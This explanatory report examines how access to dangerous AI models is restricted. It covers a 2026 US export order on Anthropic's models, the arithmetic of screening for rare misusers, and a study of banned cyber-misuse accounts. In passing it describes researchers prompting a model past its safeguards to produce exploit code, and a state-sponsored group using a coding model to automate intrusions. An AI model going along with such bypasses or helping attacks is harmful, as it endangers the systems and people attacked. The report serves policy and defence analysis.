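# Which user attributes predict misuse when access to dangerous AI is restricted

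## Who gets access to dangerous AI, and the three kinds of test used to decide

Some AI models can help a user break into computer systems or work towards a biological weapon, so the companies that build them, and the governments that oversee those companies, restrict who may use them. A gate is any rule that decides who may use a model or a more capable version of it. An attribute is anything a gate can check about a user, such as citizenship, location, employer, finances, account history, or the requests the person types. Misuse means using a model to cause or prepare serious harm. Most people who ask for access don't intend misuse, but a gate that relies on a poor predictor of it turns many of them away and can still admit the few who do.

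### The order of 12 June 2026

On 12 June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The letter required Anthropic to get a government licence before releasing two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Commerce had sent companies private letters of this type before, mostly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

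Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. They share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon reported this to administration officials on the evening of 11 June. At 1 pm the next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models, an Anthropic source said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and by about 10 pm users had lost access to Fable 5.

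The two sides disagree about how much the bypass mattered. Anthropic tested other models on the same material and found that all of them, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable and that Amodei had refused to fix it. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, while a source close to Anthropic denied any refusal. These accounts concern a product flaw and the company's response to it, not the conduct of foreign users.

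*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. It is unclear how the White House came to suspect this. Anthropic said officials had never raised the suspicion with the company, which already prohibits use of its products from within China.

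Lutnick's letter warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models or obtain them through others, as Reuters reported in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The regulation he cited applies to a defined set of countries, but the order applied to every foreigner, a mismatch that Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls odd. In a letter of 18 June, four members of Congress asked Lutnick for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). A month later Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and admitted that no interagency review had taken place (S&P Global, 2026). No official in these accounts claims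 that foreigners misuse models more often than Americans do.

Anthropic shut the models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An email address and a payment card do not establish a user's nationality, and the company often has no contact with the end user. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that requests also reach a model through other firms' internal tools and automated agents, and that the person behind a request may be a foreign employee of an American customer.

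The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 for Anthropic's own foreign staff and for a list of approved organisations "and their foreign national employees", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Anthropic agreed in exchange to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and found that it blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless coding work. All the changes that either side announced concerned the safeguards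 or the company's promises, and Anthropic still could not tell foreigners from Americans.

### Nationality, identity and behaviour

Over those three weeks the same two models sat behind each of the main kinds of gate in turn.

A nationality test decides access by citizenship, and a location test decides it by where the person is. Lutnick's letter combined the two, covering every foreign destination and every foreign person. The nationality test comes from US export law, which has long had a "deemed export" rule that treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as shipping it to that person's home country. It is unsettled whether someone who types a question into a model and reads the answer has received any technology. The Harvard Law Review essay finds that theory a considerable stretch, because the user never sees the model's code or its weights, the numbers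 that make up the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal framework plausible on its face but doubts that remote use counts as an export.

Identity and credential tests depend on who a person can prove they are. Banks developed the practice as know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which verify who a client is and sometimes ask what they want the service for. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that the US government require the same of firms that supply the computing power for advanced AI. AI companies now apply a version of KYC in trusted access programmes, which give vetted users a model with fewer restrictions than the public gets. OpenAI reserves unrestricted use of its cyber models for vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic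 releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic offers its current restricted model to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* product page. Lutnick's letter of 26 June also set a test of this kind. It replaced citizenship with employer as the deciding attribute, so a French analyst at a listed firm could use Mythos 5 and an American at an unlisted one could not.

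The remaining kind of test relies on what people do with a model and the setting they do it in. Fable 5 launched with such a test. Its classifiers examine each exchange and block those that look like harmful security work. Since the relaunch, blocked requests have gone to an older model. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests it believed to be harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. It also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that its staff can study attempted bypasses, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Evidence of what people do with a model is a behavioural signal. Contextual signals come from a person's circumstances, such as their institution, stated project, contacts and funding.

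A nationality or identity check usually happens once, before the person has done anything. A behavioural gate applies throughout use, so the same person can pass with one request and fail with the next. In June, the government responded with a nationality gate after Amazon's researchers had defeated a behavioural one. This reduced the number of people who could try the bypass but did not fix it, and it would have worked just as well for anyone with an American passport. Rozenshtein adds that a ban on foreign staff could shut out some of the researchers needed to repair the fault.

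### One person, several countries

Whether a person counts as foreign depends on the rule. For example, Anita Rao, an invented engineer, was born in Kenya, holds Indian citizenship, and later became a permanent resident of the United Kingdom. Her employer has its headquarters in Japan and has sent her to Germany for three months. A rule could treat any of these five countries as hers.

| Rule | What counts | Result for Rao |
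|---|---|---|
| Regional block on logins | Current location | Germany |
| Commerce Department export rules | Most recent citizenship or permanent residence | United Kingdom |
| State Department arms rules | Every citizenship past or present, and permanent residence; on some readings birthplace | India and the United Kingdom, perhaps Kenya |
| Order of 12 June | Whether she is a "foreign person", or outside the US | Refused |
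| Letter of 26 June | Whether her employer is on the approved list | Refused, until she joins a listed organisation |

The Commerce row follows an example in *Deemed Export FAQs* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that runs export controls. In that example, an Indian citizen with British permanent residence counts as British, even when visiting Germany or the United States. The State Department row comes from two university compliance guides that differ slightly. Boston College's *Key Definitions* refers to all citizenships held now or in the past, and University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports* adds country of birth.

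If Rao obtained a US green card, she would stop being a foreign person under the Commerce rules, even though her relatives, savings and opinions had not changed. Who she works for can also override everything else. If she worked for an organisation on the Entity List, the US register of restricted foreign organisations, and came to an American firm on sabbatical, BIS would treat anything the firm taught her as a transfer to that organisation. If she had resigned first, her old job would not have that effect.

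Even specialists sometimes confuse citizenship, foreign-person status and birthplace. Some press accounts said the June order limited the models to US citizens, although the regulatory definition of a foreign person excludes permanent residents. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that the order locked most engineers at leading US laboratories out of their own models, because up to 70% of the technical staff there are foreign-born. But some of those engineers have naturalised or hold green cards, and the order did not restrict them. The share locked out was therefore lower than the foreign-born share, but the 70% figure doesn't show by how much.

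No entry in the table records a person's foreign ties, meaning relatives, contacts, money, travel or obligations that link someone to another country, whatever their citizenship. BIS considers such ties only when it cannot tell which country a person belongs to. It then examines family, professional, financial and employment ties to find which country the person is more closely tied to.

### Misuse and diversion

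The June letters also treated two dangers, misuse and diversion, as one. Diversion means passing a model, its outputs or controlled knowledge to a party that isn't allowed to have them. A criminal who gets a model to write ransomware has misused it without diverting anything. An employee who copies a model's weights for a foreign intelligence service has diverted it, perhaps without ever typing a harmful request, so screening for people like the criminal would probably miss the employee.

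Amazon's report was about misuse, since it showed that a member of the public could get help with attacks. Lutnick's stated reason for the controls was the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models or acquire them by diversion. When he withdrew the controls, the announcement mentioned only "diversion risks", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

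Export control developed mainly to prevent diversion. BIS justifies its review of foreign employees by arguing that no way of disclosing technical know-how is more effective than working side by side in a laboratory or on a factory floor. That reasoning applies to a researcher who handles the weights inside an AI company, but it applies poorly to a paying customer, because the weights never leave the company's servers. A customer can still divert something by passing on answers, lending out the account, or distilling the model, which means asking it a massive number of questions and training a rival model on the replies. But distillation on a useful scale needs heavy traffic, which shows up in account records regardless of the customer's nationality.

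Evidence about one danger is therefore not enough to draw conclusions about the other. Records of convicted spies mostly cover diversion by trusted insiders, while AI companies' reports on banned accounts mostly cover misuse by strangers. A high rate of foreign ties among the spies would be little help to a company in predicting which customers will attempt a cyberattack.

### The case for nationality tests

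The best argument for a nationality test is that a government can give its citizens orders and can threaten them or their relatives at home. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, for example, obliges citizens and organisations to support state intelligence work. Someone with a clean record, a real job and no wish to hurt anyone could be made to share their access with such a government. Checking that person's character or past requests before the government contacted them would not reveal the danger. On this view, citizenship is the only attribute that identifies who can make demands on the user.

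States are also the most capable misusers. In late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets, according to Anthropic's account, cited in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose the June order, concede that a model with strong offensive abilities and failed guardrails could give a hostile actor real advantages against fragile financial and infrastructure systems.

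Foreign offenders are also harder to punish. American police can arrest an American who attacks a hospital's computers, and the threat of arrest deters some people. US prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in 2014, but none has stood trial. There is more reason to restrict access for people who are unlikely to be punished for misuse.

A citizenship rule is also quick to impose, and a crude rule for a few weeks may be better than a precise one that arrives too late. An official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Commerce could act in an afternoon, with no public rulemaking and no sign-off from other departments. Citizenship is a yes-or-no test that needs no expert to interpret a user's requests,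 and the safeguard that did interpret requests had just failed.

These arguments are serious, but each supports a narrower or different rule than a ban on all foreigners. Coercion is a reason to worry about certain governments and people with ties to them. A naturalised American whose parents live under such a government faces the same pressure as a visitor from that country, yet the order admitted the American and refused Canadians and Japanese. How hard it is to prosecute offenders depends mainly on where they are, and police in Ohio can arrest a foreign student as easily as a local one.

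The argument from speed also has a gap. Although Lutnick could issue the rule in an afternoon, Anthropic could not apply it. Only a company that had checked its users' documents beforehand could have sorted those users overnight, and it would already have been using an identity test.

In practice, the order's new restrictions were also not the ones the argument calls for. Axios noted that Anthropic was already blocking adversary countries, so the new restrictions fell on allies and on foreigners living in the United States. In *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, Ferren would keep targeted measures against China and drop the blanket approach. Most of the case above would still support a test limited to citizens of a few named states, and that is the version worth considering.

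### What an attribute has to do

Only evidence can show whether even the narrower test works, and whether a verified laboratory job or a suspicious run of requests is a useful signal. An attribute is useful only if it is markedly more common among people who misuse or divert models than among people who do not. Finding that many offenders share an attribute therefore proves little until someone has counted how many harmless people share it.

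The number of harmless people a gate refuses matters because harmless users far outnumber those who mean harm. Anthropic said that Fable 5 had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people when it went offline. Even if one user in ten thousand had meant harm, a gate that refused one harmless person in a hundred would have turned away about a hundred harmless people for each offender it could have caught.

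Last, an offender may be able to fake the attribute. People can disguise their location by routing a connection through another country, and their citizenship by using an account that somebody else opened. Credentials take more effort to forge, though a real employee can lend them out. Behaviour can also be disguised, because although an attacker must at some point ask for help with the attack, the request may look like a defender's. By Anthropic's description, the technique that set off the June order consisted essentially of asking the model to read a body of code and fix any flaws, which a defender would also ask.

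## What the arithmetic of rare offenders does to any test

Even if nobody could fake an attribute, the number of harmless people a gate refused for each misuser would still depend on the base rate and on how common the attribute is among offenders and among everyone else. The base rate is the share of would-be offenders in a population before anyone applies a test.

### Counting the people a gate flags

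In an invented example, 1,000,000 people apply to a company for access to a restricted model. Of these, 100 would misuse it and 999,900 would not, so the base rate of misuse is 0.01%.

Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000,000 applicants are misusers. Attribute A is a broad characteristic, such as ties to certain countries, that 60% of misusers and 15% of harmless applicants have. The 60% is the test's sensitivity, and the 15% is its false positive rate. If the company refuses everyone with A, it stops 60 misusers and turns away 149,985 harmless people. Misusers are then 60 of the 150,045 people refused, or 0.04%, which is the test's positive predictive value.

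The general rule comes from the same counting. Let there be M misusers and N harmless people, and let a share s of the misusers and a share f of the harmless people have the attribute. The flagged group then contains s × M misusers and f × N harmless people. Dividing one by the other gives the odds that a flagged person is a misuser:

(s × M) / (f × N) = (M / N) × (s / f)

M / N is the prior odds, the odds before the test. s / f is the likelihood ratio, how many times more common the attribute is among offenders than among everyone else. This is Bayes' rule in odds form: posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio. Here the prior odds are about 1 to 10,000 and the likelihood ratio of A is 60 / 15 = 4, so the posterior odds are about 4 to 10,000, or 1 to 2,500.

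Signal B is a rare pattern in someone's account history, such as a run of requests that closely matches a known attack. It occurs in 50% of misusers and 0.1% of harmless applicants.

| | Attribute A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 0.1% |
| Likelihood ratio | 4 | 500 |
| Misusers flagged | 60 | 50 |
| Harmless people flagged | 149,985 | about 1,000 |
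| Positive predictive value | 0.04% | 4.8% |

Although B has the lower sensitivity, it is 125 times as informative about anyone who has it. Even so, about 95 of every 100 people with B are harmless. A flag would need a likelihood ratio of about 10,000 to make misuse as likely as not.

Rarity alone does not make offenders impossible to find. *Extreme Rare Events Identification Through Jaynes Inferential Approach* points out that a needle may be easy to spot in a box of black granules, but a bamboo knitting needle is not easy to spot among bamboo shoots. The difficulty depends on how closely offenders resemble everyone else, which the likelihood ratio measures. The formula applies equally to behaviour and background, so a suspicious type of request would do as badly as A if 15% of harmless users also made it.

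### Using a weak attribute to choose whom to check

A company can also use A to decide whom to examine. Suppose it admits everyone without A, examines the account history of everyone with A, and refuses only those who also have B. If having A makes B no more or less likely, both among misusers and among harmless people, the likelihood ratios of A and B multiply to 2,000. The company then refuses 30 misusers and about 150 harmless people, so one in six of those it refuses is a misuser.

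Most harmless people with A are now delayed rather than refused. But 70 misusers now get in: 40 who don't have A and so were never examined, and 30 who have A but not B. Examining all million applicants for B would have caught 50 misusers, but it would have wrongly refused about 1,000 people and required 850,000 more examinations.

So A helps the company choose whom to examine when it can't examine everyone. A random group of 150,045 applicants would include 15 misusers on average, while the same number of people with A includes 60. This matters if an analyst needs an hour to establish whether someone has B. If software can check every account for B at almost no cost, the company has little reason to look at A first.

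The gain also depends on the independence assumption. Suppose B partly reflects logins from abroad, which are more common among harmless people with A. If 600 of the 1,000 harmless people with B also have A, the company refuses 30 misusers and 600 harmless people. Misusers then make up 4.8% of those refused, the same as for B alone, so adding A has not improved the test. A company that combines citizenship, location and login patterns could easily count the same fact three times.

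### The polygraph table

US federal agencies use the polygraph, or lie detector, to screen staff for spies. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council took a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and calculated how many spies and non-spies would fail at two settings of the test.

| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal staff who fail | Spies who pass | Spies as a share of those who fail |
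|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Limits false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% |

The likelihood ratio is about 5 at the sensitive setting and about 51 at the strict one. Both settings use the same test, so moving to the strict one misses more offenders and moving to the sensitive one flags more innocent people. The committee called this an unacceptable choice for screening at the Energy Department, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons.

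Overall accuracy is nearly meaningless when offenders are this rare. The strict setting classifies over 99.5% of employees correctly, but passing all 10,000 without testing anyone would classify 99.9% correctly and catch no spies. A vendor who quotes overall accuracy for a misuse detector has not provided either of the figures that matter.

The table also rests on assumptions that favor the polygraph. It assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The National Research Council reported a median of 0.86 in laboratory data, and its committee judged that laboratory results overstate accuracy in the field. The committee's 57 studies all concerned specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, rather than the vague questions that screeners ask. The committee also warned that people who pose major security threats have the strongest reasons to learn countermeasures.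 The table's base rate is a guess, ten times the one in the example above. At that lower rate, the strict setting would flag 20 misusers and about 3,900 harmless people.

If agencies used the polygraph at all, the committee wanted a failed test to trigger a detailed investigation, never to decide someone's job. This is the same two-stage design, and the committee saw its weakness. Doctors can follow a crude screening test with a more accurate one, but no such follow-up existed for the polygraph. The example simply assumes that signal B is available. A company that flags people by a weak attribute and has no better second check will either refuse them or give them access anyway.

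The committee allowed that polygraph screening might deter some wrongdoing and prompt confessions because people believe it works, but worried that the same belief would lead officials to relax other precautions. The Energy Department later cut its screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

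### How to spread a limited number of checks

In the example, a person with A is about 8.5 times as likely to be a misuser as a person without it. William Press proved in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (2009) that checking people with A 8.5 times as often takes, on average, no fewer checks to find the offender than ignoring A.

Suppose one person in a population is the offender. Let p be the probability that it is a given person, and let q be the share of all checks that go to that person. If they are the offender, the screener needs 1/q checks on average to reach them, so the expected number of checks is the sum of p/q over everyone. If checks are in proportion to risk, q equals p, each term is 1, and the sum is the size of the population. The sum is the same if everyone gets an equal share of checks. Proportional screening is no faster on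 average than uniform screening because it repeatedly checks the same harmless high-risk people.

The best rule lies in between. Giving a person slightly more checks lowers the sum at a rate of p/q². At the optimum this rate must be equal for everyone, or the screener could gain by moving checks from one person to another. So q should be proportional to the square root of p, and someone with nine times the risk should get three times as many checks.

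Press assumes that the risk estimates are accurate, that a check always recognises the offender, and that the screener keeps no record of whom they have already cleared. In a supplement, he relaxes the second assumption and finds that people whose offences are recognised less reliably should get more checks. A group whose misuse is four times harder to recognise should get twice as many. His result holds for any attribute that carries a risk estimate. ASIS's *Traditional Profiling Ineffective, Study Says* (2009) notes that his study did not separate behavioural factors from racial or ethnic ones.

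Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, replied that Press had minimised the wrong quantity. A bomber boards one plane, so the screener needs to stop them on that occasion, and finding them later doesn't help. The screener should therefore minimise the chance of escape by checking the highest-risk people until the checks run out. In Meng's illustration, with 880 passengers and 220 checks, the attacker escapes 15% of the time under this strategy, 33.75% under the square-root rule, and 75% if everyone has an equal chance of being checked.

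The invented example shows both results. The table assumes that every check works and that each round has 150,045 checks, enough to check everyone with A.

| How the company spreads its checks | Share checked, with A / without A | Misusers found in one round | Average checks to find a given misuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chance for everyone | 15% / 15% | 15 | 1,000,000 |
| In proportion to risk | 60% / 7% | 39 | 1,000,000 |
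| Square root of risk | 34% / 12% | 25 | 780,000 |
| Equal numbers of harmless people from each group | 50% / 9% | 34 | 860,000 |
| Only people with A | 100% / 0% | 60 | 40 misusers never found |

The fourth row follows a compromise proposed in *The Logic of Profiling*. The paper agrees with Meng that stopping only the highest-risk group is most efficient, but for fairness it proposes stopping equal numbers of innocent people from each group. Its abstract describes this compromise as close to maximally efficient, but on these numbers the compromise finds only a little over half as many misusers in one round as checking only people with A.

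Which column matters depends on what the gate protects. Someone who could copy a model's weights needs to succeed only once, so Meng's criterion fits. A company that samples its users' conversations for human review each week is nearer to Press's case, since a user who looked harmless last week may not be harmless this week. Press's result matters little for a one-time check at sign-up, because the company can record whom it has cleared. Press noted that a government able to screen each person once, in order of risk, would do better than any of his sampling rules. In the example, that one-time screening would take about 275,000 checks on average.

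Both results need accurate risk estimates. Targeting works when the estimates are good. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* found that police officers frisked even the lowest-risk people they stopped more than 40% of the time, and that frisking only people with a high probability of carrying a weapon would recover almost as many weapons with far fewer frisks. When the estimates are poor, targeting can also corrupt the evidence. In UT Austin's *Racial Profiling to Limit Terror Attacks Is Fundamentally Flawed* (2010), Press gave the example of police who breathalyse people named Patrick more often than others. They will catch more drunk Patricks, conclude that Patricks are a bigger problem than they thought, and test them even more. Press argued that uniform sampling is better in practice because it is robust to false assumptions. Meng partly agrees, since over many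 rounds uniform sampling comes within a constant factor of the best possible escape rate without any knowledge of who is risky. In a single round, however, the difference in Meng's example is fivefold.

### Groups that test the gate first

The arithmetic so far assumes that offenders do not react to the test. In *Carnival Booth*, a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) examined what happens when they do. They studied the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS), which scored US airline passengers and sent those with the highest scores for an extra search. The profile was secret, but passengers could tell when they had been picked.

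A terrorist group can exploit this by first sending a member on an ordinary flight with nothing illegal in their bags. If the airport picks that member for an extra search, the group tries someone else. Once a member has flown several times without an extra search, the group gives that member the weapon.

Suppose that an airport can search 8% of passengers thoroughly, and that a thorough search catches an attacker 75% of the time while the standard check does so 25% of the time. If the airport picks people at random, its chance of catching the attacker is 0.08 × 75% + 0.92 × 25% = 29%. Under CAPS, it might instead search the 6% of passengers with the highest scores and another 2% at random. If the profile selected 60% of attackers and nobody had tested it, the chance would be 0.62 × 75% + 0.38 × 25% = 56%. But if a group uses test flights to find a member whom the profile never selects, that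 member faces only the random searches. The chance is then 0.02 × 75% + 0.98 × 25% = 26%, slightly lower than if the airport had picked everyone at random.

In a simulation of 7,000 attacks per setting, CAPS became worse than random selection once the group required four clean flights before attacking. This barely changed when the simulated profile was more accurate. Chakrabarti and Strauss chose the 75% and 25% figures arbitrarily, and the real distribution of scores was secret, so we can learn little from the size of the gap. The mechanism needs only that people can see whether the system picked them, that scores stay fairly stable, and that a test run is safe.

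Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, pointed out that the argument also assumes an unlimited supply of members, a profile that scores each of them independently, and attackers who are not deterred by any risk of failure. In their counterexample, a lone attacker has a 60% chance of being selected for a thorough search, which catches 85% of attackers. The standard check catches 20%. The attacker will act only if the chance of success is at least 25%. Without a test flight, that chance is 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 80% = 41%, so they go ahead. With a test flight, there is a 60% chance that they learn they are on the high-risk list and give up. Otherwise they attack and succeed 80% of the time, so the overall chance of a successful attack falls to 32%.

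The reply weakens the claim that profiling is always worse than random selection, but it does not restore much confidence in profiles. A group doesn't need unlimited members to get past one. If a profile flags each member independently with a probability of 60%, a group of five has a 92% chance of containing at least one member it does not flag. Independence is the weaker assumption, because five officers of the same foreign service probably share the attributes that a nationality test checks. The service would then have to recruit an outsider, but it would not need test runs to learn this, because the rule is public and people know their own citizenship.

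Deterrence probably also works less well for AI accounts than for aircraft. A would-be hijacker who fails can expect prison, but someone who is refused an AI account can often open another. A company can make probing harder by linking accounts that belong to the same person or group, and by not immediately revealing which signal led to a refusal.

Both papers found that improving the check everyone undergoes raises the chance of stopping an attacker. Chakrabarti and Strauss found that raising the standard check from 25% to 40% would lift the random system's catch rate from 29% to 42.8%. Martonosi and Barnett, using their own illustrative figures, calculated that a one-point improvement in the check everyone undergoes adds a full point to the chance of stopping an attacker, while a one-point improvement in the profile's ability to pick out attackers adds only 0.3 of a point. In an AI service,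 the check everyone undergoes is the set of safeguards on the model itself.

### When a catastrophe could justify many false positives

Supporters of broad gates can reasonably reply that if one misuser could help start an epidemic, refusing 2,500 harmless people to stop that misuser may be worthwhile. This reasoning is valid in form, and it can be written as a calculation.

Let c be the cost of wrongly refusing one harmless person, and L the expected harm that refusing one misuser prevents. Refusing everyone in a flagged group is worthwhile when

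posterior odds × L > c

Refusing everyone in a group is worthwhile only if L, the expected loss from each misuser, exceeds c, the cost of refusing one harmless person, multiplied by the number of harmless people per misuser. If c is $1,000, L must exceed about $2.5 million for attribute A and about $20,000 for attribute B. If each misuser has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, L is $100 million, and refusing everyone with A easily pays for itself.

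Refusing everyone without A also becomes worthwhile if L is large enough. That group contains 40 misusers and 849,915 harmless people, or about 21,000 harmless people per misuser, so refusing them is worthwhile once L passes about $21 million. A gate based on A is therefore the cheapest policy only when L is between $2.5 million and $21 million. Below that range, the company should not refuse people for having A, and above it, the company should refuse all applicants. For B, the range is $20,000 to $20 million. A weak attribute should affect decisions only over a narrow range of L, and a large enough catastrophe is an argument for withholding the model or for much better checks on everyone.

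The answer also swings with inputs that nobody knows well:

- **Harm prevented.** L is the harm that the refusal prevents, not the harm that the misuser intends. If nine in ten refused misusers would get the same help from another model, L falls from $100 million to $10 million, and a gate based on A becomes the cheapest policy after all.
- **Base rate.** If there were one misuser per million applicants and not 100, L would have to exceed about $250 million to justify refusing people with A. At $10 million, the company should then admit everyone.
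- **Likelihood ratio.** This requires the share of harmless people who have the attribute, which records of offenders alone cannot supply.
- **Cost of a wrongful refusal.** If the refused person would have used the model to repair hospital software, c could be far more than $1,000.

*Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* shows that the best threshold for declaring a forensic match also depends on the base rate, here the proportion of guilty people among the suspects, and on how bad each kind of error is. It also reports an objection from the legal scholar E.K. Cheng, who argues that courts should not simply maximise utility, because they also owe each innocent person a low risk of wrongful conviction. Applied to an access gate, that principle would cap the false positive rate even when a higher rate would increase total utility. The cap could be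 looser than in court, because losing access to a model is much less harmful than prison, but a rule that refuses every harmless member of a group would exceed almost any cap for that group.

Examining everyone with A instead of refusing them all changes the result more than most adjustments to L. Suppose that examining an account for B costs the company and the user a combined $20. Examining everyone with A and refusing only those who also have B costs about $3 million in examinations and $150,000 in wrongful refusals. This stops 30 misusers at about $105,000 each, compared with $2.5 million each for refusing everyone with A.

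## What AI companies' records of misuse show

Only the companies that run the models can watch misuse as it happens, so their records are the only direct evidence of who misuses AI. OpenAI has published reports on banned accounts since February 2024, and Anthropic since 2025. Their investigators read what banned users typed, so the reports describe misusers in detail. But the reports contain almost nothing about harmless people with the same attributes, so they can't show how much more common an attribute is among misusers than among harmless users.

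### The 832 banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic, their employer, had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and company investigators had found the accounts. Anthropic banned others in the same year, but the study includes only those with enough detail to identify the attack techniques the user had asked for. The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the methods attackers use at each stage of a break-in. This gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

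They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts: the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed to the harm they wanted, and the damage they did or could have done. Security analysts usually multiply such factors, so a zero on one makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues added them because multiplying would have hidden some worrying cases. For example, a beginner experimenting with a coding tool may produce a working exploit without meaning to, and a malware author may not have a known victim yet. The score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

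| Attribute of the account | Relation to the risk score |
|---|---|
| Technical skill of the user | r = 0.28 |
| Number of techniques used | r = 0.27 |
| Interface (chat, coding tool, or direct connection from the user's software) | No significant difference |
| Moving between machines inside a compromised network | Mean score 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts |

The square of the correlation coefficient r is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation in risk scores and the number of techniques for about 7%. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, and attributes the small gap to the model doing much of the technical work. The interface made no difference. About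 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run programs.

The strongest marker was lateral movement, in which an attacker who has broken into one machine uses it to reach others on the same network. Users of only 54 of the 832 accounts asked for help with this. A few other techniques used after a break-in, such as stealing stored passwords, were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as among all accounts. Common preparatory work, such as disguising malicious files, was about equally frequent among the highest- and lowest-risk accounts.

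Checking for lateral movement would still miss most accounts that scored medium risk or higher. At least a third of the 832 accounts, or about 280, scored that high. Even if all 54 accounts with lateral movement were among them, they would make up less than a fifth of that group.

The account with the maximum score of 100 belonged to the Chinese state-sponsored group behind the largely automated operation of late 2025. It used 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. The group differed in how it combined its techniques, connecting Claude Code to ordinary security-testing tools and letting the model carry out whole stages of the attack, choosing each next step based on what it found. MITRE ATT&CK has no entry for this kind of orchestration.

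Guru and colleagues expect orchestration to remain a useful marker for longer than any single technique. The share of accounts scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, partly because less skilled users began asking for help inside live networks. Better detection may explain some of the rise. If the trend continues, requests that now distinguish the most dangerous accounts will become common among all misusers.

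### Why the study cannot separate misusers from other users

Anthropic had already banned every account in the study, so the results rank misusers against one another and offer no comparison with harmless users.

The records don't show how often legitimate users make the same requests, and that rate can change what a request indicates. Suppose that one in 10,000 ordinary subscribers asks for help with moving through a network. The share among the banned accounts was 6.5%, so the likelihood ratio would be 650, and the request would be a strong warning sign. Now suppose that a trusted access programme admits people who test clients' networks for weaknesses, and one in five of them asks for the same help. The ratio would fall to about 0.3, and someone who made the request would be less likely to be a misuser than someone who didn't.

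Selection may also have weakened the correlations. Anthropic could score only accounts that it had noticed and that contained enough detail to analyse. The data would therefore miss skilled attackers who did serious harm and hid it well, as well as beginners who did little and left few traces. Both groups fit the pattern of risk rising with skill, so the correlation between skill and risk may be stronger among all misusers than the reported r = 0.28.

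A different problem is that parts of the score overlap with the attributes it is compared against. Technical skill was one ingredient of the score, so the two would have been correlated even if skill had no effect. Guru and colleagues therefore removed skill from the score before calculating the 0.28 correlation. Removing it left the ranking of accounts almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.96 between the two versions.

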